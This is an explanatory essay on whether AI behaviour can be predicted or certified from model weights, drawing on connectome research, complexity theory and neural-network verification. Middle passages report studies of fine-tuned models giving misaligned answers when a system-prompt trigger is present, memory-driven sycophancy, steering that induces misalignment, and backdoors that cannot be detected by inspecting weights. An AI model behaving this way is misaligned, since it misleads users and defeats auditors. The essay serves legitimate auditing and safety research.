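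Inspection did help with simpler questions. In the same study, every pathway that supplied at least 2% of an identified neuron's input could drive that neuron at some level of stimulation, while seven pathways that supplied 0.03% or less could not. Researchers can apply this rule just by counting synapses, but it predicts what the simulation will do, which may differ from what the living fly does. Researchers also use inspection to find candidates to test, and Marder, who is wary of overselling connectomes, thinks they will be valuable for this purpose.

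Supporters of connectomes can point out that the gaps are turning out to be specific and fixable. Biologists can measure an electrical synapse, a wrongly predicted transmitter or a neuropeptide receptor and add it to the model. The theory of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar suggests that resolving the remaining unknowns may take only a modest number of recordings, and that those recordings are far less useful without the wiring diagram. Shiu and colleagues predicted a good deal with a single free parameter, which would be hard to explain if wiring had only a minor influence on behaviour.

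Sceptics reply that the best results come from favourable cases. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding because biologists already knew which neurons sense sugar and which muscles respond, and the route between them is short. Nobody has predicted from a connectome how an animal will behave over an hour, as it gets hungry, learns and changes its mind. The stomatogastric ganglion has only about 30 neurons, yet Marder still describes understanding its dynamics and modulation as challenging after decades of work. She also argues that adding detail to a simulation can make it less accurate, because each detail brings its own approximations.

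The supporters seem to have the stronger case on short, fast pathways from the senses to the muscles, and the sceptics on behaviour that depends on an animal's internal state. Both should be cautious about predictions that something will not happen. The worm's map had no strong route from RID to URX, ADL or AWB, yet all three responded to RID. The fly simulation predicted that 95 types of cell had no role in extending the proboscis, but 4 of them did extend it. Anyone trying to rule out a dangerous capability in an AI model would need this same kind of prediction.

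## Where the comparison between brains and AI weights holds and fails

The mixed record of connectomes suggests an argument against auditing AI models through their weights:

1. A connectome is a complete record of how a nervous system is built.
2. Biologists who have a complete connectome still cannot reliably predict what the animal will do, or rule out that it will do something.
3. Weights are to an AI model what a connectome is to an animal.
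4. Therefore an auditor who has a model's complete weights cannot reliably predict what the model will do, or rule out a dangerous capability.

Premise 2 is a fair summary for the worm but too pessimistic for the fly. Simulations built from the fly's wiring predict several reflexes, and researchers have sometimes worked out what a circuit does by inspecting its connections. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, give the example of Dm3 neurons in the fly's visual system, which used to look randomly scattered. The wiring diagram showed that they form three subtypes, each aligned with an axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Researchers predicted from the connections alone that the circuit processes shapes and edges, and recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction.

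Premise 1 contains the more serious mistake, because a connectome is complete only as a list of connections. It does not show how strong a synapse is, how easily a neuron fires, how quickly it responds, or which chemicals are present, and it often does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits.

Premise 3 fails for the same reason. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) makes the comparison and notes that a connectome "will only tell neuroscientists which weights are non-zero". People who study artificial networks also have the values of the weights.

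For the hidden unit with 20 inputs and a secret pattern, a connectome would show only that all 20 inputs connect to the unit. This is true whatever the pattern is, so all 1,048,576 patterns would remain possible. Adding the sign of each connection would identify the pattern.

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model to estimate the strength and timing of synapses from images that also show which molecules are present. Training it would require data from tissue that has been both imaged this way and tested electrically, and no standard data set of that kind exists. If this worked, neuroscientists would have estimates of values comparable to the weights that an AI auditor can already read exactly.

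### Missing information and hard extraction

A model's weights, architecture and code together determine its output for every input. An auditor who has all three can still fail to predict the model's behaviour, but not for the same reason that a biologist with a brain's wiring diagram can fail to predict what the brain will do.

A biologist trying to predict behaviour from a brain has too little information, whereas an auditor with a model's weights has enough but may not be able to finish the calculation. Similarly, someone who knows only that two whole numbers add up to 100 can't identify them, because many pairs fit. The product of two primes does identify them, so 8,633 can only be 89 times 97. But when the primes are much larger, finding them can take longer than anyone can wait.

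Missing information requires new measurements, while information that is present but hard to extract requires better methods and more computing power. Fly wiring is an example of missing information. Lappalainen and colleagues trained networks with identical wiring, and the same cell type preferred opposite directions of motion in different networks, so analysing the wiring alone could not have settled which direction was right. An auditor of an AI model can also check her conclusions easily by running the model, or by changing any weight and running it again. Biologists can run such checks only slowly and on a few cells at a time.

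Voss and colleagues name three obstacles to extraction: nobody knows in advance what each unit represents, many important effects pass through several layers, and there are too many weights to look at. A tiny network illustrates the problem with indirect effects. Two hidden ReLU units receive the same number x, one with weight +1 and the other with weight −1, and the output is their sum. That output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x, so almost any change in x changes it. But multiplying the weights along each path and summing gives 1 − 1 = 0, which wrongly suggests that x has no effect.

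Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One of its units detects boundaries between coarse and fine texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Some units two layers earlier excite it in one arrangement and inhibit it in the other, and when the researchers multiplied the weights together, the two effects cancelled out. They acknowledge that they mostly looked at the largest weights and do not know how much the many small ones matter.

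The experiments on worms and flies are weak evidence that a model's behaviour can't be predicted from its weights without running it, because most of their failures came from missing quantities that a weights file contains. The conclusion may still be true, since complexity theory shows that some questions about weights are intractable in the worst case. For someone who has to decide next month whether to release a model, information that is hard to extract can be as bad as missing information.

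Some of the missing quantities do have counterparts that a weights file lacks:

| Missing from a connectome | Counterpart in an AI system | Does an auditor of the weights have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and sign of each synapse | Size and sign of each weight | Yes |
| How easily each neuron fires | Biases and activation functions such as ReLU | Yes, with the architecture |
| Time constants | Order of the layers, and the loop that produces one token at a time | Yes, with the code |
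| Signals that bypass the synapses | None, since every signal inside the network follows an operation in the code | Nothing is missing |
| Chemical state at a given moment | System prompt, vectors added to activations, other settings | No |
| Current activity and recent experience | The conversation so far | No |
| Changes through learning | Stored memory, adapters, later fine-tuning | Only if the operator supplies them |
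| Body and surroundings | Tools and whatever they return | No |

### What can change while the weights stay the same

Whoever runs an AI system makes many choices that are not stored in the weights file. Some of these choices resemble neuromodulation because they change how the network responds to many different inputs without changing the weights, and their effect ends when the operator reverses them.

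In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour can change with its system prompt, the text an operator places before the user's messages. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 90% insecure code, written without any warning to the user, and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. They asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. With no system prompt, at most 2.1% of the answers were misaligned, a category that covers harmful advice and similar behaviour. With the same weights and a system prompt telling the model to fill in a code template and give its answer as a Python string, 43.3% were misaligned.

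The user's own words can have a similar effect. In another experiment, 20% of the recipes used to fine-tune GPT-4o were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

A system prompt resembles a neuromodulator in its effect, since a few lines change the response to every question that follows. But it works more like a smell or a sound, because it enters as ordinary input. The rest of the conversation is closer to an animal's recent experience. It helps auditors that prompts are inputs, because the weights already determine how Dubiński and colleagues' model responds to the code template, and a certificate that covered every possible input would cover that one too. However, an auditor can't learn from the weights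 whether anyone will use the template.

Stored memory also reaches the model as text. Many AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, keep notes in files and reread them in later conversations. This resembles learning more than neuromodulation, because the notes have specific content and can last indefinitely. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes how an agent can accept a user's claim, save it in the user's profile, and rely on it in a later chat without access to the original conversation. According to *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), the PersistBench benchmark tested 18 leading models for sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) caused by stored memories, and the median failure rate was 97.8%.

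A model's tools are like a brain's body and surroundings, not like a neuromodulator. For example, OpenAI designed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to use web search and run Python code. The weights determine the model's search queries but not which pages come back.

Sampling settings affect how the software chooses a token from the model's scores. The main setting is temperature, a number the software divides every score by before applying the softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at temperature 1, 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2. Temperature is a little like a chemical that makes neurons respond more or less sharply, but it acts only after the network has finished its calculation.

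Other settings change how long a model reasons before it answers. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3% on a mathematics competition at several hosting companies but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. Azure's outdated software ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so every request ran at medium instead of high. After Microsoft updated the software, the score rose to 93.3%. Hosts still differ, though. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 hosts in late 2026, with accuracy ranging from 78% to 104% of a reference version's.

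Numerical precision, the number of digits the chips keep, affects a model more like random noise than like a neuromodulator. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation across the 12 combinations of about 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit format and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

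An adapter changes the weights that a model effectively uses, so its closest biological counterpart is a change in the synapses. Unlike with most synaptic changes, the operator can remove it instantly. An auditor who examines the base model without the adapter is examining a different network from the one in use. The same mismatch can occur without an adapter, because cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026).

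The closest match to neuromodulation is steering, in which the operator adds a vector to the model's activations while the model runs. *EasySteer* (2025) gives the formula as h + αv, where h is the activation vector at some layer, v is a direction that represents a concept such as honesty or refusal, and α sets the strength. This works much like a neuropeptide that supplies a steady extra current. The 20-input unit's total is normally 1 − d, where d is the number of mismatches, so the unit fires for only one input. If someone adds 2 to that total, the unit fires whenever d is 0, 1 or 2, which covers 211 inputs.

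Steering can bring out behaviour that a model would not otherwise show. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares a base model with a copy fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. The researchers ran both on the same prompts, averaged the difference between their activations, and added the result to the base model's residual stream. The base model then behaved badly on a broad range of questions, although its weights had not changed. *Dopamine* (2026) adapts a network to new tasks by changing which units take part and how strongly, while keeping the original weights frozen. The paper explicitly draws an analogy between this method and biology but does not claim biological realism.

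A certificate for the original network does not cover a steered one, because steering changes the calculation and not just the input. Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to adding a bias to that layer, so if the operator discloses the vector, the auditor can easily include it in the weights and analyse the resulting network.

### Text generation as a counterpart of dynamics

An animal's neurons connect in loops and take time to respond, so its neural activity at one moment affects its activity at the next. A transformer has no loops within a forward pass, but the software around it creates one by feeding each new token back in. The weights specify a single step, from the text so far to the probabilities of the next token, while most behaviour people care about takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

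Repeating a step can turn a negligible difference into a large one. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and by the end of 1,000 tokens there were 80 different texts. The answers diverged because the server added numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it was handling. When the engineers kept the order the same, all 1,000 answers were identical.

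Two runs on the same question can split where two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, rounding errors moved "have" to 46.65% and "know" to 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead, and the rest of its answer could differ.

The loop also makes small errors in an audit matter more. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each token of turning towards a harmful answer, independently of the other tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one such turn is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. An auditor who underestimated the chance per token by just 0.1 percentage points could conclude that there was no risk.

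If the prompt is known, the temperature is 0 and the order of arithmetic is fixed, the weights and code determine the entire text, however long. All the information needed to predict the text is then available, but it is hard to extract without running the model. Shortcuts sometimes exist, like the one GPT-6 Astra found for the hidden counters in small networks, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for predicting the text of a large language model.

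When the loop passes through a user, a website or a file of stored notes, some of the information needed to predict the model's behaviour is missing, because part of each new input comes from outside the model. The auditor is then in much the same position as a biologist who has a map of an animal's brain but does not know what the animal will encounter. A certificate for such an agent would have to hold for any text those sources might supply.

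## What theory says can be decided from weights

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, shows why an auditor may be unable to compute an answer even when the weights determine it. For some questions, the number of steps grows so fast with the size of the network that no computer could finish. For others, no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

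### A logic puzzle inside a network

The difficulty is easiest to see in a network built from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables with "or". A clause may negate a variable, as in "not a, or b, or not c". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

A proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem is quick to check, but n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations, and every known method of finding a solution takes exponentially long on the hardest cases. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

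To turn a puzzle into a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when a, b and c are all 0, which is the only case where "a or b or c" is false. Otherwise it outputs 0. Where a clause negates a variable, 1 − a takes the place of a. Three clauses on four variables give three units:

- "a, or b, or c" becomes u₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b − c).
- "not a, or b, or not c" becomes u₂ = ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(a − b + c − 1).
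- "not b, or c, or d" becomes u₃ = ReLU(1 − (1 − b) − c − d) = ReLU(b − c − d).

The output unit is y = ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃). It is positive only when all three units are 0, which means every clause is true. If a is 1 and the other inputs are 0, all three units are 0 and y is 1. If a and c are 1 and b is 0, then u₂ is 1 and y is 0. Each clause rules out 2 of the 16 possible inputs, with no overlap, so y is positive for the other 10.

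Sixteen inputs are easy to try, but the same method works for a puzzle with 300 variables, which has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs. Suppose a positive y triggers some unwanted behaviour. Anyone with a fast way to tell from the weights whether any input triggers it could also solve 3-SAT fast, by building the network for each puzzle and checking its weights.

Apart from the biases, this network's weights are all −1, 0 or 1, and a reader can say exactly what each unit does, as with the 20-input unit and its secret pattern. But here hundreds of simple conditions have to hold at once, and a reader can know every one of them without knowing whether they are compatible. Researchers who can explain every part of a network may still be unable to answer a question about the whole network.

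A single input is enough to prove that the output can fire, but proving that it never fires, which is what an auditor would want, may take an extremely long proof. No known type of proof stays short for every puzzle without a solution, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

### Exact results for ReLU networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether some input meets one set of linear conditions while its output meets another.

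Their inputs can be any real numbers, which breaks the simple version of the reduction. If all four inputs above are ½, every clause unit gets a negative total and outputs 0, so y is 1. This happens for every puzzle, with or without a solution. Katz and colleagues added a component to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that it let other values through.

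One of Sälzer and Lange's repairs gives each input x two extra units, ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½), which add up to the distance between x and ½. If x must lie between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The new output is the sum of these distances minus the clause units. With four inputs, it equals 2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The network needs only one hidden layer, here with 11 units, so the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT) even for networks with a single hidden layer.

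Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, for any choice of those two numbers. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, extends the result to networks that use only ReLU units.

They also traced the difficulty to the number of ReLU units. Once it is specified which units are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a suitable input exists. But k units can have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. If the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

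### Transformers that read text of any length

Theorists often study transformers with no limit on the length of the input text. Some questions then become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every such transformer.

In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer in a simple class, whether it accepts at least one text. These transformers have two layers of ordinary softmax attention and no information about the order of the tokens, and each one accepts or rejects a text. They can test polynomial conditions on how often each token occurs. For example, one can accept a text only if the square of the number of x's, minus twice the square of the number of y's, equals 1. A text with three x's and two y's passes, because 9 − 8 = 1. An algorithm that could decide whether each such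 transformer accepts at least one text could therefore also decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do that.

The proof needs texts of unlimited length and numerical precision that grows with them, which real models do not have. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) showed that the question is still undecidable for transformers whose heads attend only to the highest-scoring tokens, even when precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. They also showed that limiting the length makes the question decidable for every class of transformer whose output a computer can calculate. For the transformers in the first result, it is then NP-complete if the effort is measured against the length limit itself. Fixing the number of bits instead also makes the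 question decidable, but answering it can still take exponential time or worse.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, explain why fixed precision helps so little. They studied transformers in which each head copies from a single position, and showed that a small one can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N sets the size of the construction. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be roughly that number of symbols long, so an analyst might check every text short enough to write down and find none that it accepts. Deciding whether one of these transformers accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is complete for the complexity class EXPSPACE. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, whereas the hardness of 3-SAT rests on an unproved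 belief.

A text whose length is a 309-digit number is not a practical threat. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window, the longest text a model can take in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10 to the power 1,280,000 different texts would fill that window. A computer could in principle check them all, so the question is decidable, but there are far too many for an auditor to check in practice.

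### Rice's theorem and generation without a limit

Rice's theorem, from 1951, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can verify an AI system.

The proof shows that any such algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "boo". To find out whether program A stops on input i, we could write a new program that runs A on i with A's output suppressed, then prints "boo". The new program prints "boo" if and only if A stops on i, so the tool could tell us whether A stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

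Rice's theorem does not apply to a single forward pass. The theorem requires a class of programs that can express any computation, including computations that never end. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. If its input has L bits, someone could run all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. This would take too long for large L, but it is still an algorithm, which Rice's theorem would rule out if it applied.

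A transformer that can generate text without a limit can use its own output as memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can carry out any computation if they may write as many intermediate tokens as they like. Earlier proofs had relied on a less realistic form of attention. In the new proof, the transformer imitates a machine that works by raising and lowering a few counters, since softmax attention is good at counting. For arbitrary inputs, the transformer also needs information about the distances between tokens. Because transformers of this kind can carry out any computation, no algorithm can decide, for every one of them, whether it will ever write a particular word.

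A real model has a finite context window, so the strict impossibility does not apply to it. If the software always picks the most likely token and drops the oldest tokens when the window is full, the model must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Melo and colleagues reply that this helps little, because a computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states and checking them all would take a far larger computer.

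An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), describes how undecidability can return in agents. A developer may cap the length of each answer but run the model in a loop that has no cap. Limiting the total number of steps makes the system's behaviour decidable again, though deciding it may take too long to be useful.

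Rice's theorem rules out a tool that is right about every program, but it allows a tool that sometimes returns "don't know" or a proof about one particular program. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties. They also suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces any that break a rule. The filter guarantees that outputs follow the rule without any analysis of the weights, but only if the rule can be written as a program.

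### Worst cases and ordinary networks

NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of a given size, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce those. Programs that solve logic problems often finish quickly on problems from industry, even though the worst cases are infeasible. Katz and colleagues made this argument in the same paper as their hardness result. Their verifier proved properties of 45 networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units, while earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 units. One property was that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

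They succeeded partly because many of the ReLU units added little to the search. If a unit is on for every input under consideration, or off for every one, the search doesn't need to try both states. If 280 of 300 units were fixed in this way, the search would have 2²⁰ on-off patterns to check (about a million) instead of the worst case of 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

This is a good reason not to treat NP-completeness as settling the question, but it is an observation about particular networks. No theorem guarantees that training produces networks that are easy to analyse, and success with 300 units is weak evidence of success with the millions in a language model. In 2024, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange knew of only a few methods for verifying transformers, all incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a property that holds. More generally, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor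 Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier needs exponential time in the worst case, and the polynomial-time methods used in practice to compute bounds are incomplete.

The appeal to typical cases is weakest when someone has deliberately hidden something in the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) together proved that inspecting the weights cannot reveal certain hidden behaviour in three classes of network. These are models trained on random Fourier features (a fixed random transformation of the input), random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and deep feedforward networks that take discrete inputs and have a frozen random first layer followed by layers that neither stretch nor shrink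 differences between their inputs too much.

The 2022 proofs apply to detectors with a realistic amount of computing time and depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. The 2026 proof shows that even detectors with unlimited time can't do much better than guessing. None of the three classes of model includes an ordinary language model. The theorems still matter when a detector finds no backdoor, because a detector that caught every planted backdoor in a test collection may be able to catch only the kinds that leave a trace.

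Every network in Bogdanov and colleagues' class, including the honestly trained ones, has pairs of different inputs that produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find such a pair. The difficulty comes from the random first layer, a common tool for compressing data, so intractable questions can arise in a natural design without anyone intending it.

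### What an architecture can rule out

Theory can also help an auditor, because some designs cannot do certain tasks, whatever their weights. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A transformer that has to answer in one step therefore cannot perform a long chain of calculations in which each depends on the one before.

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) surveys proofs about which problems transformers can solve. If each attention head attends only to the leftmost of its highest-scoring tokens, no choice of weights lets the transformer determine whether a sufficiently long string of bits contains an even number of ones, or more ones than zeros. Transformers with softmax attention can do more because they can count, but they can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve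 with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, where each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote.

In the shuffled-cups task, five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, someone reads out a long list of swaps, and the solver must give the final order. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses the mathematical version, composing permutations of five elements. Most theorists expect that no TC⁰ circuit can do this, but they have not proved it. The claim that softmax transformers cannot do it therefore rests on an unproved assumption, unlike the result about even numbers of ones, which is a theorem.

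Both kinds of result concern what happens as inputs grow, which limits their use in an audit. Five cups allow ten swaps, so there are only 10,000 lists of four swaps, and a transformer could memorise the answers. The theory does not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail. It also covers only tasks that require long serial calculation, and recalling a dangerous recipe from training data may require very little serial calculation.

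### How step-by-step reasoning lifts the limits

Most current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token takes another forward pass, so the number of sequential calculations depends on the length of the reasoning as well as the number of layers.

Tracking the cups becomes easy when the model writes out their order after each swap. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, then swapping 2 and 5 gives BECDA, and swapping 1 and 3 gives CEBDA. Each step needs only the latest order and the next instruction, so a fixed number of layers is enough for a list of swaps of any length.

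The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it may take. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer remains fairly close to TC⁰. If the number of steps is proportional to the length, it can do every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do. The cup task is one of these, because the cups have only 120 possible orders. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that, with polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

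These results describe what some choice of weights could do, and training may never find that choice. If an architecture is proven incapable of something, an auditor can rule out that ability in every model that uses it. After a proof that the architecture is capable, the auditor still has to examine each model's weights or test its behaviour, because a particular model may or may not have the ability.

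The extra steps need not appear as text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word, and cites proofs that this can match or exceed written reasoning with the same number of repetitions. An auditor who relies on a limit on depth has to count these repetitions too. When the operator's software sets the number of steps, the auditor cannot find that number in the weights file.

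## Bounds and averages calculated from weights

When an exact answer is out of reach, an auditor may be able to calculate an approximate one in two ways, using only the weights and a description of the possible inputs. The first is to calculate a bound, a number that the output can never exceed. Even a loose bound, one far above the largest actual output, proves that no higher output is possible. The second is to estimate the average output, or how often some event happens. Such an estimate can be very accurate, but it doesn't prove that any particular output or event is impossible.

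A toy network with two inputs and two hidden units can illustrate both methods:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ is larger, the first unit outputs the difference and the second outputs 0. If x₂ is larger, the reverse happens. So y is the distance between the two inputs.

### Pushing intervals through a network

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Interval propagation carries these ranges through the calculation, one operation at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, and adding the two gives a maximum of 2 for y. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive at the same time. Interval propagation gives a higher bound because it tracks each unit's range separately and ignores how the units are related.

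This slack compounds with depth. Three copies of the toy network can replace three numbers between 0 and 1 with the distances between each pair. These distances also lie between 0 and 1, so the true maximum stays at 1 however often the step is repeated. But the calculated bound doubles each time. The first step gives a bound of 2, so in the second step each difference lies between −2 and 2, and each distance gets a bound of 4. After ten steps the bound is 1,024.

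One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1, and the other case works the same way. But the number of cases can double with each extra unit. Bounding each unit by a straight line takes less computation. Write z for x₁ − x₂. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2, and ReLU(−z) is never above (1 − z)/2. Adding the two lines cancels z and gives an upper bound on y of exactly 1. In a deep network, however, the approximations build on one another, so the bounds become loose again.

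The size of network these tools can handle depends mainly on the question. The drone networks that Katz and colleagues verified over wide ranges of inputs had only 300 ReLU units each. In 2022 the annual verification competition added VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the questions about it concern small changes to a single photograph. Small changes leave most units fixed on or off, which limits both the slack and the number of cases. Bounds on a model's behaviour over all its possible inputs exist only for far smaller networks.

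### Proofs that use what a model has learned

Most verifiers work from the architecture and ignore how a particular trained network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were the first to use an understanding of a network's mechanism to shorten a proof about it, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head, no MLP layers and 8,320 weights. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

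The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. Gross and colleagues confirmed this from the matrix that gives the attention score for every pair of numbers. The matrix's largest singular value was about 620 times its second largest.

All the proofs have the same form. A general theorem shows that a calculation on the weights of any model with this architecture returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. Applying it to one model's weights then gives a guaranteed lower bound on that model's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

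The longest proof simply runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A much shorter one checks only sequences that contain at most three distinct numbers. Because softmax attention takes a weighted average, a model that is right on all the simpler sequences related to an input must also be right on the input itself. Together with 100 still cheaper variants, these make up the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. Some of the results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

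| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism, with the averaging trick | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Use cruder approximations of two matrices | about 2 million | 28.3% |

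The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points weaker. Beyond that, even small reductions in length weaken the bound considerably.

The averaging trick reduces the same kind of slack as in the toy network. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of a sum of two terms that depend on the same number. Minimising each term separately is quick, but it may assume two different values for that shared number. If the second term depends mostly on the shared number and only slightly on anything else, one can move the second term's average into the first term, where the shared number is already accounted for, and minimise only the small remainder separately. The trick doubled the guarantee.

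The guarantee also depends on how accurate the explanation is. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof must assume the worst possible value for the model's performance. Among proofs that kept only the first component of the score matrix, the bounds tended to be tighter for models in which that component was more dominant. A compact proof therefore also tests the explanation it uses, since a wrong or incomplete explanation yields a weak bound.

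Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle to scaling "compounding structureless errors". The score matrix is a product of four matrices, and replacing it with its first component causes only a small error. Approximating each of the four matrices separately would save more work, but the error bound must then hold even if the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

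If 10,000 independent errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, most of them cancel and their total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this, which would be a serious problem for models with dozens of layers.

The follow-up work has also been small in scale. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and gave contradictory explanations that both looked valid. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), which Jaburi co-wrote, proposed a fuller explanation and tested it by turning it into a proof. For one group of models, the proof took about a third of the time needed to try every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy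 for 45% of the models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to choose between competing explanations.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that researches AI safety theory, published analyses of even smaller trained networks. The smallest one described in ARC's *AlgZoo* has ten weights. It takes two numbers in sequence and outputs the position of the smaller. ARC's researchers showed from the weights that the network is right everywhere except in slivers of the input space where the two numbers are nearly equal. They calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Their method examines each region in which the network is linear, and the number of these regions grows exponentially with depth.

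Gross and colleagues suggest that dealing with structureless errors may require giving up on the worst case and estimating what typically happens. In the example with 10,000 errors, the answer would then be "about 1" instead of "at most 100".

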